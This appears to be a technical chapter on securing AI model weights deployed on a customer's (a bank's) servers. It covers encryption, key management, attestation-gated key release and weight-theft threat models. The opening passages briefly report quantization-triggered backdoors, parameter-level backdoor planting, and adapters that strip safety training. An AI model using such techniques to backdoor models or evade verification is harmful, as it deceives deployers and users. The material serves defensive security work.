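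Small quantization errors are weak evidence that a quantized model is safe. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared models that looked harmless at full precision and became malicious after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7%. Ordinary rounding could make such a model malicious without producing suspicious errors. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which might hardly affect a layer's average error. If the conversion tool always gives the same output for the same input, a verifier with access to the parent model can repeat the conversion and compare digests. Matching digests confirm where the quantized copy came from, but someone still has to test how it behaves.

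An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without altering its original files. In the common low-rank form, the program replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

Adding an adapter does not change the base model's digest. The bank could load the approved model with an adapter that removes its safety training, and a verifier that checked only the base digest would accept it. The loader therefore has to measure the adapter too, and the signed manifest should list the exact combination of base model and adapter. If the bank wants to train adapters on its own records, the model's owner can let the loader accept adapters the bank has signed, but the owner then gives up much of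 its control over the model's behaviour.

Full fine-tuning changes the weights, so the resulting model needs a new digest, which whoever did the fine-tuning should sign. The publisher's name is a poor substitute for a signed link to the parent model. As Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out, the name identifies who released a model but not necessarily everything the model derives from. For example, Composer 2, from the coding company Cursor, was partly built on Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese start-up.

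Cisco's Model Provenance Kit checks whether two models are related. It first compares their architectures and, if the result is unclear, examines patterns in the weights that tend to survive fine-tuning. The kit classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related without examining their weights, so it could mistake an independently trained model for a copy. It also can't replace a digest, because it would still classify a backdoored copy of the owner's model as related to the original.

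## Where weights and their keys are kept

The checks on the loaded model protect only the copy on the bank's server. Before shipping that copy, the model owner has usually made many others, most of them in plaintext.

### The copies a model leaves behind

A training program regularly saves the current weights to a file, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. Before a copy of the weights reaches the bank's confidential VM, researchers have copied checkpoints to test them, other teams have fine-tuned them, and the storage system has backed them up.

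| Copy | Where the plaintext is | Who can usually reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | GPU memory and checkpoint files | Researchers and the cluster's administrators |
| Evaluation and research copies | Test servers, sometimes laptops | The researchers, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Backups | Backup storage, if the original files were unencrypted | Backup administrators, sometimes at another company |
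| Copy prepared for shipping | The machine that encrypts it, until someone deletes the original | Whoever runs that machine |
| Encrypted copy in storage | Nowhere | Nobody without the key |
| Serving copy in a TEE | Private CPU memory and GPU memory | Nobody, if the hardware and the approved software are sound |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research institute RAND (2024), lists finding extra copies of the weights as one way to steal a model. Some copies are deliberate, such as backups, but the security team may protect them less well than the main copy. Others are forgotten, such as a temporary copy a researcher meant to delete. RAND's examples come from other fields. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million people, and attackers found Uber's user data in backups outside its main systems. According to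 *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, although this is becoming less common.

RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's leaked through an employee of a customer with early access. Better protection of the companies' own servers would not have prevented either leak.

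A thief could steal an earlier checkpoint instead of the finished model. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as capable as the finished model, and one from before safety training may answer requests that the finished model refuses.

Suppose that each year a thief has a 2% chance of stealing the weights from the serving machines and a 5% chance of stealing them from an unencrypted checkpoint. If the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of theft is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. A TEE that cuts the serving machines' risk to a tenth reduces this only to 5.2%, while cutting the checkpoint risk to a tenth instead would reduce it to 2.5%.

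The owner can start by making fewer copies of the weights. RAND points out that most people who use them don't need to read them freely, so an evaluator can send prompts to a protected server instead of copying the model to a test machine.

The copy prepared for shipping is harder to avoid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of dealing with it. The owner can secure the training machines as well as possible, encrypt the finished model and immediately destroy the plaintext. Or it can train and encrypt the model inside a TEE, so that its own staff never have access to the plaintext. The first way is much easier, but it leaves the weights exposed throughout training. Either way, the owner has no plaintext to fall back on if it loses the key.

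### Data keys and wrapping keys

A key management service (KMS) stores keys and performs only the operations its policy allows. To encrypt the weights directly with a key in the KMS, the owner would have to send the whole model through the service. If the service accepted 4 KB per request, a terabyte of weights would take 244 million requests.

Envelope encryption avoids this by using two keys:

1. The owner's machine generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weights with it.
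2. It sends the data key to the KMS, which encrypts it with a wrapping key that never leaves the service.
3. The machine stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the plaintext data key.
4. To load the model, an approved machine sends the wrapped key to the KMS, which unwraps it and returns the data key if its policy allows.

The KMS handles only a few dozen bytes, however large the model is. To replace the wrapping key, the owner has to re-encrypt only the data key, not the terabyte of weights. Replacing it doesn't protect the weights from a thief who already has the data key, because that key hasn't changed. It also doesn't protect them from a thief who copied the old wrapped data key and later obtains the old wrapping key, so the owner has to destroy the old wrapping key after replacing it.

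Encrypting the weights also gives a thief a much smaller target, the key. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and that many experts consider it infeasible to leak all the weights through a side channel. But a side channel can still leak a key. At 100 bits per second, leaking a terabyte would take about 2,500 years, while leaking a 256-bit data key would take less than three seconds. Limiting how much data can leave the building therefore protects plaintext weights well but does almost nothing to protect the key.

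### Splitting a terabyte into pieces

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB. A common choice for encrypting it is AES-GCM, the mode that NVIDIA also uses on the link to the GPU. AES-GCM needs a nonce, which here means a number that the owner never uses twice with the same key. For block number i of a message, it computes

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(data key, nonce ‖ counterᵢ)

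The counter has 32 bits, and AES-GCM reserves two of its values, so one nonce can cover at most (2³² − 2) × 16 bytes, or about 68.7 GB. After that the counter would repeat, and the program would combine two different blocks of weights with the same mask. The owner therefore has to split the model into at least 15 pieces.

Much smaller pieces are more practical. AES-GCM produces one tag for each piece, and the loader shouldn't use any of the decrypted data until it has checked the tag. With the largest possible pieces, it would have to hold 68.7 GB in private memory before knowing whether the bank had altered them. With pieces of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes), it needs only a little memory at a time. The model then has

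1,000,000,000,000 / 67,108,864 ≈ 14,901.2

so 14,902 pieces, the last of which is only about 10.8 MB. Each piece needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, which adds about 417 KB to the whole model.

Splitting the model creates a new problem, because an attacker can rearrange pieces without altering any of them. AES-GCM can include additional data in the tag without encrypting it, and the owner uses this to fix each piece's position:

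tagᵢ covers pieceᵢ, the artifact digest, i, and the total 14,902

Suppose a bank administrator swaps pieces 500 and 501 on the disk. When the loader reads piece 500, it checks the tag with the number 500, but the owner computed that tag with 501, so the check fails. If the tags didn't include the position, both pieces would decrypt correctly, and the model would run with some of its weights in the wrong places. Including the total lets the loader detect whether someone has cut off the end of the file.

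A separate data key for each version, which keeps the bank from loading an old model, also protects the encryption itself. If the owner encrypted two versions with the same key and the same nonces, the masks would cancel out:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

A thief with the ciphertexts of both versions could see which weights had changed. If the thief also had the plaintext of one version, such as a public model that the owner had fine-tuned, they could compute the other without the key.

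Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's usage limits, especially if the owner encrypts several models, or one model repeatedly, with the same key. The limit per nonce affects even a single model of this size. NIST, the US standards agency, allows 2³² messages per key with random nonces, and this model would reach that limit only after about 288,000 encryptions.

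### What a hardware security module adds

An ordinary KMS is software on a server, so an administrator of that server may be able to copy the wrapping key from memory. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores the wrapping key. The KMS sends the wrapped data key to the HSM, which unwraps it without revealing the wrapping key.

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for HSMs, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites it. The upper two of its four levels require a device to erase its keys when it detects that someone has opened it. Server TEEs have no comparable defence, but an HSM is far too slow to run a model.

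The HSM also releases the data key for any request that the KMS passes on, so someone who can make the KMS approve a request can get the key without touching the HSM. Once the data key reaches the bank's server, the HSM has no control over it, and the copy in the TEE is as exposed as it would be without an HSM. The HSM does make the wrapping key much harder to steal, which matters most when that key protects many models.

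### Where to put the key management service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS. Each leaves different people able to decrypt the weights.

| Placement | Who could decrypt the weights | What the owner has to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud provider's KMS, in the owner's account | The provider, the owner's cloud administrators, and anyone who takes over either | Very little, since some services already support policies for TEEs |
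| A KMS on the owner's own server | Whoever controls that server | A secure KMS, a protected network connection, and correct checking of attestation evidence |
| A KMS inside the serving TEE | Anyone who defeats the TEE or its software | A secure KMS that can keep its keys when the TEE restarts |

The cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient place to keep the key. But if the provider also hosts the model, it has both the encrypted weights and the key to decrypt them, which is a problem for an owner who uses confidential computing because it doesn't trust the provider. Only software rules keep the provider from using the two together, and a thief who takes over an administrator's account can change those rules.

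If the owner keeps the keys on its own server, it no longer depends on the provider's honesty. An intruder in the cloud account can no longer edit the key-release policy, but the owner's own administrators still can, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic go too far when they write that this placement eliminates the risk of an attacker editing it. The owner also takes on work that cloud companies have large teams for. A mistake in checking attestation evidence could release the key to a program on an ordinary laptop, and the verifier flaws that Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems disclosed show that specialists make such mistakes too.

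In the third placement, the TEE generates the key itself and never sends it anywhere, so there is no outside connection to intercept and no administrator has a copy. But some VM-based TEEs have no permanent private storage and can't produce the same secret twice. In those TEEs, the key exists only in encrypted memory, and a power cut destroys it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the TEE running permanently, which they say complicates the engineering further. AMD's SEV-SNP can derive a repeatable key from the chip and the VM's measurement, but a replacement server can't derive the same one.

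For the bank's model, the best of the three placements is the second, in which the owner keeps the KMS and its HSM on its own premises. The bank's server still receives the data key each time it loads the model, but the bank cannot access the wrapping key, and the owner can refuse the next request. There is no cloud provider, so the nearest equivalent to the first placement would be the bank's own KMS, which would give the key to the suspected party. A KMS inside the bank's server would leave the key permanently in a building where someone could attach an interposer, and would make it hard for the owner to stop the server from decrypting the model again.

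The third placement suits an owner that runs its own data centre and wants protection against its staff. The machines are in buildings it controls, so an administrator with a copy of the key is a greater concern than physical attack.

Wherever the KMS is, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key and limiting how many copies of a model share one key. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. This works because a server that runs for weeks needs the key only at the start. Keeping the KMS offline doesn't fully protect it, though. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests on classified networks, which should have no outside connection, find unintended communication about 300 times a year.

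### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a model owner needs depends on who might steal the model. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system can probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and other leading hacking organisations |
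| SL5 | The most capable states, when the model is a top priority for them |

RAND based the levels on literature and on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker by roughly averaging the experts' opinions. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. Their views on whether an attacker could reconstruct a model from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously impossible. The levels are therefore informed judgements, and no one has measured how often a system at a given level withstands an attack.

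For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report sets three conditions:

- The TEE has protections against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights is generated and stored confidentially inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that it doesn't leak the weights.

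Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the second condition effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE. Their reading is somewhat more credible because Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs co-wrote the RAND report, but his involvement also means the two documents aren't independent.

Today's server TEEs don't meet the first condition on their own, because AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Putting the key inside such a TEE meets the second condition but makes failing the first more serious. An owner that wants SL4 protection therefore needs a building guarded by someone other than the bank.

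RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes what an SL5 data centre might be like. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, some of them connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Designers include only the features the system needs and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical parts. Such a centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND says that proven technologies are enough to build one today, but it also recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so a working centre would still take time.

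A wider effort is under way to turn SL5 into a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* cites US intelligence rules for secure rooms as well as sources on cryptography.

### The SL3 framework

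SL5 is a distant goal for most companies. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, offers a more immediate plan. It proposes 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders, which address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce step by step, aiming for completion within six to 12 months, but a company with weights on many researchers' machines may need longer.

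RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reproduces the part of the catalogue that covers cryptography in *System and Communications Protection (SC)*, which contains 139 controls and enhancements. SC-12 covers generating, distributing, storing and destroying keys. One of its enhancements calls for an organisation to keep physical control of its keys when an outside provider encrypts its stored data, which favours a KMS on the owner's premises. SC-28 covers stored data, which for a model owner includes checkpoints and backups.

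NIST wrote the catalogue for any organisation with sensitive information. Many employees use ordinary company records in readable form, but almost nobody needs to read a model's weights. A model owner can therefore apply the catalogue's access controls more strictly than most organisations can.

### What developers say about their own practice

AI companies reveal little about how they store their weights. The speaker in *Security* could give only a personal estimate of their security level because none of them states it publicly. The secrecy is reasonable because a detailed description would help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company protects its old checkpoints as well as its serving machines.

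IFP, a Washington think tank, examined leading companies' published commitments and concluded that the companies did not plan to secure their systems robustly. For models that substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind's plan at the time called for SL2, which would not stop a crime syndicate or an insider. IFP attributes such choices partly to competition, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Companies revise these policies often, so IFP's finding may not apply to current plans.

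Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs is more detailed than a policy commitment, but it is a reference design, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic keeps its own keys in any of the three places.

### Stealing the ciphertext now and decrypting it later

Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the owner to store encrypted weights less securely than unencrypted ones, because strong encryption makes the weights unreadable. However, a thief can copy the encrypted files and keep them until they can be decrypted, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The bank can do this without breaking in, because the owner delivered the encrypted files to its disk.

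The thief might eventually get the key by breaking into the KMS, or someone might find a weakness in the encryption or build a quantum computer large enough to break it. Breaking into the KMS requires no advance in mathematics and is probably the greater danger.

Weights encrypted with AES under a 256-bit key are fairly safe from quantum computers, because the best known quantum attack would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is out of reach. But a large quantum computer could break the Diffie-Hellman exchange that systems commonly use to protect the data key on its way from the KMS to the TEE. A thief could record this traffic today, recover the data key years later and decrypt the stored weights. The same applies if the owner wraps the data key with RSA or another public-key method that quantum computers can break.

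Post-quantum key exchange closes this route. In ML-KEM, a method NIST standardised in 2024, the receiver publishes a public key. The sender uses it to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext from which only the receiver can recover that secret, then encrypts the data key with the secret. Nobody knows an efficient way to break ML-KEM, even with a quantum computer. At its middle security level, the public key and ciphertext total about 2.3 KB, which is negligible beside a terabyte of weights.

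Corvex (2026), a company that rents out GPU servers, announced a product that uses ML-KEM for this step. Corvex says the private key for the exchange never exists outside the GPU's protected memory and the plaintext weights never enter the server's main memory. This would improve on the usual arrangement, in which the confidential VM holds the weights in plaintext and then encrypts them again for the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this direct route as a possible design. Corvex's announcement gives no test results for the route, and its claim that protection is now "a certainty" is inconsistent with the attacks on the hardware it uses.

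Post-quantum key exchange protects only the exchanges made after the owner adopts it, not those a thief has already recorded. It also doesn't replace the signatures on attestation evidence. Breaking those signatures wouldn't decrypt old recordings, but an attacker with a quantum computer could forge new evidence and request the key in the ordinary way. AMD's root certificates last 25 years, so such forgery could become possible while certificates that verifiers accept today are still valid.

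An owner retiring a model that will stay dangerous can also destroy every copy of the wrapping key and the data key, including any kept for emergencies. A later break-in at the KMS then can't make the stolen files readable.

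## Releasing a key to an attested machine

The wrapped data key is on the bank's disk beside the encrypted model, and the wrapping key is in the model owner's HSM. The bank's confidential VM needs the plaintext data key to load the model. The owner can't build the key into the VM's image because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, such an image is normally unencrypted, and anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it to find the key. The VM therefore has to request the key after it starts, and its messages to the key broker pass through a host that the bank's administrators control.

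### One release from start to finish

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the VM puts a temporary public key in its signed evidence, and the KMS uses that key to encrypt its reply. With a nonce and GPU evidence added, a release to the bank's eight-GPU server has nine steps:

1. *The VM makes a temporary key pair.* It generates a private key k and a public key K in protected memory. If it had no key of its own, the host could read the data key on its way in. A new pair for each release also keeps a thief with an old k from opening later replies.
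2. *The broker sends a nonce.* The VM names the model it wants and receives a random number n, which the broker will accept once and only for a short time. This prevents the bank from answering with old evidence.
3. *The GPUs report their state.* Each GPU signs a report that contains n. Without these reports, the VM might load the weights onto a GPU in normal mode.
4. *The CPU signs the parts together.* The VM computes D = H(n ‖ K ‖ H(R₁ ‖ … ‖ R₈)), where R₁ to R₈ are the GPU reports, and puts D in the report data field. This prevents the host from substituting its own public key or the reports of other GPUs.
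5. *The verifier checks the evidence.* It recomputes D and goes through the checks described earlier, which exclude imitation chips and unapproved software.
6. *The broker applies the release policy.* This prevents a sound machine from getting the key to a model it has no right to run.
7. *The broker encrypts the data key.* The HSM unwraps the data key, and the broker encrypts it to K and signs the result. The host sees only ciphertext.
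8. *The VM recovers the data key.* It checks the broker's signature, decrypts the reply with k and then erases k. The signature check prevents anyone else from supplying a key.
9. *The VM decrypts the weights.* It works piece by piece in private memory and checks each tag, so altered or rearranged pieces cause an error.

The signature in step 7 is necessary because K is public and anyone can encrypt to it. Without it, a bank administrator could encrypt a different model under their own key and send that key to the VM. The owner's weights would stay secret, but the bank's customers would get answers from a model that nobody had approved. The VM's image should therefore contain the broker's public key, so that the launch measurement covers it.

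A toy version of RSA, a common public-key method, shows how the encryption works. Suppose K consists of the numbers 3 and 33, k is 7, and the data key is 4. The broker computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The VM computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The host has seen 3, 33 and 31, and with numbers this small it could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out k. Real RSA keys have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor numbers that long with an ordinary computer. An owner worried about future quantum computers would use ML-KEM for this step.

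The binding in step 4 also makes a relay attack pointless. If the host replaces K with its own key K′, the verifier computes H(n ‖ K′ ‖ …), which doesn't match the signed D. If the host forwards the genuine K, it receives a reply it can't decrypt. Unlike a client in attested TLS, the broker encrypts with the key in the evidence. This protection fails if an attacker obtains k.

### A sample policy and three requests

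For the bank's server, the owner might write this policy: release the key for version 2 of the model only if

- the processor and all eight GPUs are on the list of enrolled chips
- the processor's security firmware is at version 8 or later and can't roll back to an earlier one
- debugging is off
- the launch measurement matches the approved image
- every GPU is in confidential mode, with approved firmware
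- the request is for the one artifact digest that identifies version 2.

The policy has to name the model because the launch measurement usually doesn't cover the weights. Even if the policy names it, the bank might request version 2 but send the wrapped key for version 1. To prevent this, the owner can include the artifact digest in the authentication tag when it wraps each data key. The HSM then fails to unwrap version 1's key under version 2's digest.

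Now suppose the broker receives three requests, with shortened nonces:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Enrolled | Enrolled | Enrolled |
| Firmware version | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Off |
| Image | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| GPUs in confidential mode | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Model requested | Version 2 | Version 2 | Version 2 |
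| Nonce the broker sent | 4417 | 6052 | 7390 |
| Nonce in the evidence | 4417 | 6052 | 4417 |
| Decision | Release | Refuse | Refuse |

Request 1 meets every condition, so the broker encrypts the data key to the VM's public key.

Request 2 comes from a genuine processor running the approved image on old firmware. If version 7 still has the StackWarp flaw, an administrator could take over the approved VM after launch and read the key from inside it. The bank can install the update, restart the server and request the key again. If the broker gives the reason for its refusal, the bank's staff know what to fix.

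For request 3, the bank restarts the server with debugging on and sends the evidence it saved from request 1. Every signature in that evidence is valid, but the CPU signed a value computed from 4417. The bank can't replace 4417 with 7390 without a new signature from the CPU, and a new report would show that debugging is on.

Even if the broker didn't check the nonce, the bank couldn't read the key it received here, because the broker would encrypt the data key to the old K and the VM erased the matching k after the first release. The check matters if k has survived, for example because an attacker extracted it through a bug in the loader. Without the check, the attacker could keep resending the old report to collect the keys of later versions for as long as the policies accepted that image, and wouldn't need to run the VM.

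### Which program on the machine gets the key

The sample policy is written for a VM that runs a single application. With Kubernetes, many applications often share one machine, called a node. Kubernetes starts programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and groups related containers into pods.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains how this undermines a release policy. The company's version of Kubernetes usually treats a whole node as one confidential VM. Nobody knows at launch which containers the node will run later, so the launch measurement can't include them. Pods on the same node therefore have the same attestation evidence. If the bank's approved node runs both the owner's inference server and a program written by a bank employee, a policy based only on the launch measurement would release the key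 to either.

Ordinary Kubernetes gives each pod an identity, which the pod presents when it requests a secret. But the platform operator controls the part of Kubernetes that issues these identities, so an administrator could issue the inference server's identity to another program. Confidential AI therefore needs an identity that the protected machine establishes for itself and can tie to the report data field.

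This was awkward for two reasons. The standard interface through which Kubernetes starts containers doesn't represent pods, so the software inside the VM has to work out which containers belong together. The containers that fetch secrets also start before the one that will use them, so the broker has to decide whether to release secrets for a program that isn't running yet.

In the company's design, a pod gets no key if either its container image or its start-up settings differ from the approved ones. The settings matter for the same reason the kernel command line does.

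EnclaveX, which has a measured kernel module, addresses the same problem by hashing the application inside the VM. Both approaches rely on the VM's own software to identify the program correctly, so an attacker who takes over the node's kernel can give a malicious program the approved identity. An owner with one valuable model can avoid much of this complexity by running the inference server alone in a confidential VM.

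### Release in the large clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each connect their key services to attestation, but they divide the work differently.

With AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's KMS checks the evidence itself. The key's policy can require a particular image hash or register value. The enclave sends its signed attestation document with the wrapped data key, and the KMS returns the data key encrypted to the public key in that document. This closely follows the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. But a Nitro Enclave has no GPU, so it suits small models and programs that only handle keys.

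Azure Secure Key Release separates the verifier from the key store. Microsoft's attestation service checks the evidence and signs a token that lists what it found. The key vault checks the token against the release policy attached to the key and, if the token satisfies the policy, encrypts the key for the VM that requested it. The vault doesn't have to interpret AMD or Intel reports. However, it will release the key to anyone with a suitable token, so a fault in the attestation service is as serious as one in the vault.

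In Google's Confidential Space, the workload exchanges its attestation token for temporary permission to use other Google services, including the KMS. The policy can specify the container image as well as the type of machine. An IETF draft describes the general pattern, in which a broker acts as the relying party and gives the workload a stable credential. The services the workload calls then don't have to handle attestation. But a program that steals such a credential may be able to use it until it expires, whereas a data key encrypted to K is useless to anyone without k.

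In all three cases, the cloud provider runs the machines and the verifier and usually stores the key too, so the model owner still has to trust the provider as a whole. None of the three helps with the bank's server, which is outside these clouds.

### Release on the customer's own machines

Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running containers in TEEs on hardware of the customer's choice. It places each pod in a small VM of its own, so pods don't share a node-wide measurement. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how such a VM obtains a key:

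1. An agent inside the VM contacts the key broker.
2. The agent collects the CPU and GPU evidence and sends it to the broker.
3. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service.
4. The service compares it with the policy and with reference values that another service supplies.
5. If the evidence passes, the broker gives the agent a token and a session number.
6. The agent uses the token to request a particular secret, which the broker fetches from a KMS or another store.
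7. A second component in the VM receives the secret and passes it to the container.

Because approval and request are separate steps, a VM could use one token to request several secrets, such as the model's key and a key for its log files. But the token describes the machine at the time of the check, so the broker should give the token a short lifetime and tie it to the VM's temporary key.

In step 4, the attestation service can send evidence from specialised hardware to a service run by NVIDIA or Intel. The owner then does not have to interpret GPU reports, but an outside company takes part in every key release. Because the VM downloads the container after launch, the policy still has to identify the container, for instance by accepting only images the owner has signed.

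Red Hat and the open-source community around Tinfoil, a confidential AI project, are exploring packaging the model as an encrypted container image, which existing software can distribute. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) outlines a design in which, after attestation, the owner transfers the private key that decrypts the image. The owner should use a different key pair for each image, since a private key decrypts everything encrypted to its public key. The bank also checks the VM before sending any data.

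NVIDIA's 2026 design for proprietary models, *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, uses the same kind of broker and assigns each task to one of the parties. The owner builds and signs the VM's image, encrypts the model, and places the key and the release policy in a KMS. The platform operator sets up the firmware, the host and the GPUs' confidential mode, and launches the VM. The verifier then issues a nonce, and the VM returns CPU evidence, GPU evidence and its own measurements, all bound to that nonce. The broker, which is part of the KMS, confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result before sending the key. The inference service accepts requests only after loading the model.

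The verifier in this flow rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state. These conditions cover most of the sample policy, but an owner who sends a model to a bank should add the list of enrolled chips.

NVIDIA's flow uses an "on-prem KMS". If this means the bank's premises, the server can restart without an internet connection, but the wrapping key is then in the suspected party's building. NVIDIA puts the key-release authority in charge of the KMS and its policies, and by default gives it no administrative access to the servers. The owner's protection therefore depends on how separate the authority is from the bank. If the bank's own staff fill the role, attestation gives the owner very little protection.

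| System | Who checks the evidence | What the workload receives | Who could approve the wrong machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's KMS | The data key, encrypted to the enclave's public key | Amazon, or an administrator of the owner's account |
| Azure Secure Key Release | Microsoft's attestation service | The key, encrypted for the VM | Microsoft, or an administrator who controls the policy |
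| Google Confidential Space | Google's attestation service | Temporary permission to use the KMS | Google, or an administrator of the owner's account |
| Confidential Containers | An attestation service that the deployer chooses | The secret, through components in the VM | Whoever runs the broker or the attestation service |
| NVIDIA's 2026 design | A verifier under the key-release authority | The model's key, over a secure channel | The key-release authority |

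The best choice for the bank's model is a broker like the one in Confidential Containers, running beside the owner's KMS. The bank then depends on the owner's broker whenever the server restarts, so the bank and the owner have to agree in advance on what happens if the broker is unreachable.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these systems uses its own format for the release policy. OPAQUE's draft standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, puts the policy in a signed file that accompanies the model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes it in *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026).

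The manifest identifies the weights and lists both the approved measurements of the serving software and the evidence the platform must supply. The builder, who owns the model, and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, sign it. The bank can read the manifest to see which model and software they approved. The manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF signature, which connects the release policy to the record of the model's origin.

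The broker stores the identity of the manifest it accepts and ignores any other that arrives with a request. Checking for valid signatures alone wouldn't be enough, because a bank administrator could write a new manifest that approves their own software, create two keys, and sign as both builder and custodian.

The release resembles the nine steps above. The broker issues a single-use challenge, and the VM's evidence covers the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key. The broker checks the evidence and encrypts the model's key with that public key.

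Siddique ran the project's public example with version 0.28.2 of its software. The first request contained the approved measurement, and the broker released a placeholder key. The second contained a measurement that wasn't on the accepted list, so the broker refused. The software made up the evidence in both cases, so the example tests the measurement comparison but not the hardware.

The standard also comes with 91 conformance cases, and the project's own software passes all of them. Help Net Security counts 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases at four successive levels. According to Siddique, they cover manifest signatures, release decisions, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models. The cases use invented root certificates in place of the manufacturers' and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. A broker that accepted any GPU signature could therefore pass all 91 but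 would also accept forged reports about GPUs in normal mode. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If so, the protocol works with real evidence as well as invented evidence. It would still need testing on the bank's own combination of processors and GPUs. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This makes it easier for others to check that the published program matches its source code, but it isn't evidence about the hardware.

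The specification hasn't reached version 1.0, and Siddique argues that an open format needs independent implementations. For now, the specification's main contribution is a policy that both parties can read and sign before the model ships. An owner could use the same kind of policy with another broker.

### What happens after release

After step 8, the VM has the data key and no longer needs the broker, which can refuse the next request but can't take back a key it has already sent. OPAQUE's draft requires the VM to renew its authorisation regularly, and to stop serving and erase the key if it doesn't. This depends on the approved software following the rule and on a clock that the bank can't set back. Siddique warns that a program can record that its authorisation has lapsed without erasing the key from memory.

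The approved software may itself expose the model. If the inference server has a function for exporting the model, perhaps because a developer used it for backups, that function still works after attestation. The owner has to search the software for such functions before approving the image.

Suppose a bank employee has copied the attestation key from the enrolled server with an interposer and uses it to forge a fourth request to the broker. On a laptop, the employee generates a key pair, obtains genuine reports from the bank's GPUs with the current nonce, and computes D. They write a CPU report with firmware version 8, debugging off and the approved measurement, and sign it with the copied key. The request looks the same as request 1, so the broker encrypts the data key to the laptop's public key. The encrypted model is already on the bank's disk, and the employee can decrypt it in an afternoon.

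Revoking the chip's certificate or changing the wrapping key can't reverse this release. Giving each customer a separate data key doesn't limit the damage either, since every customer's files decrypt to the same weights.

A log of releases might at least reveal the theft, because an extra release would stand out if the owner compared the log with the bank's restarts. The owner could also have one of its own staff approve each release, only after the bank announces a restart. The thief would then have to wait for a planned restart and send the forged request in place of the real one. The real server would need a second release soon afterwards, which should prompt the owner to ask why.

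## Who can change the rules, revoke access and recover keys

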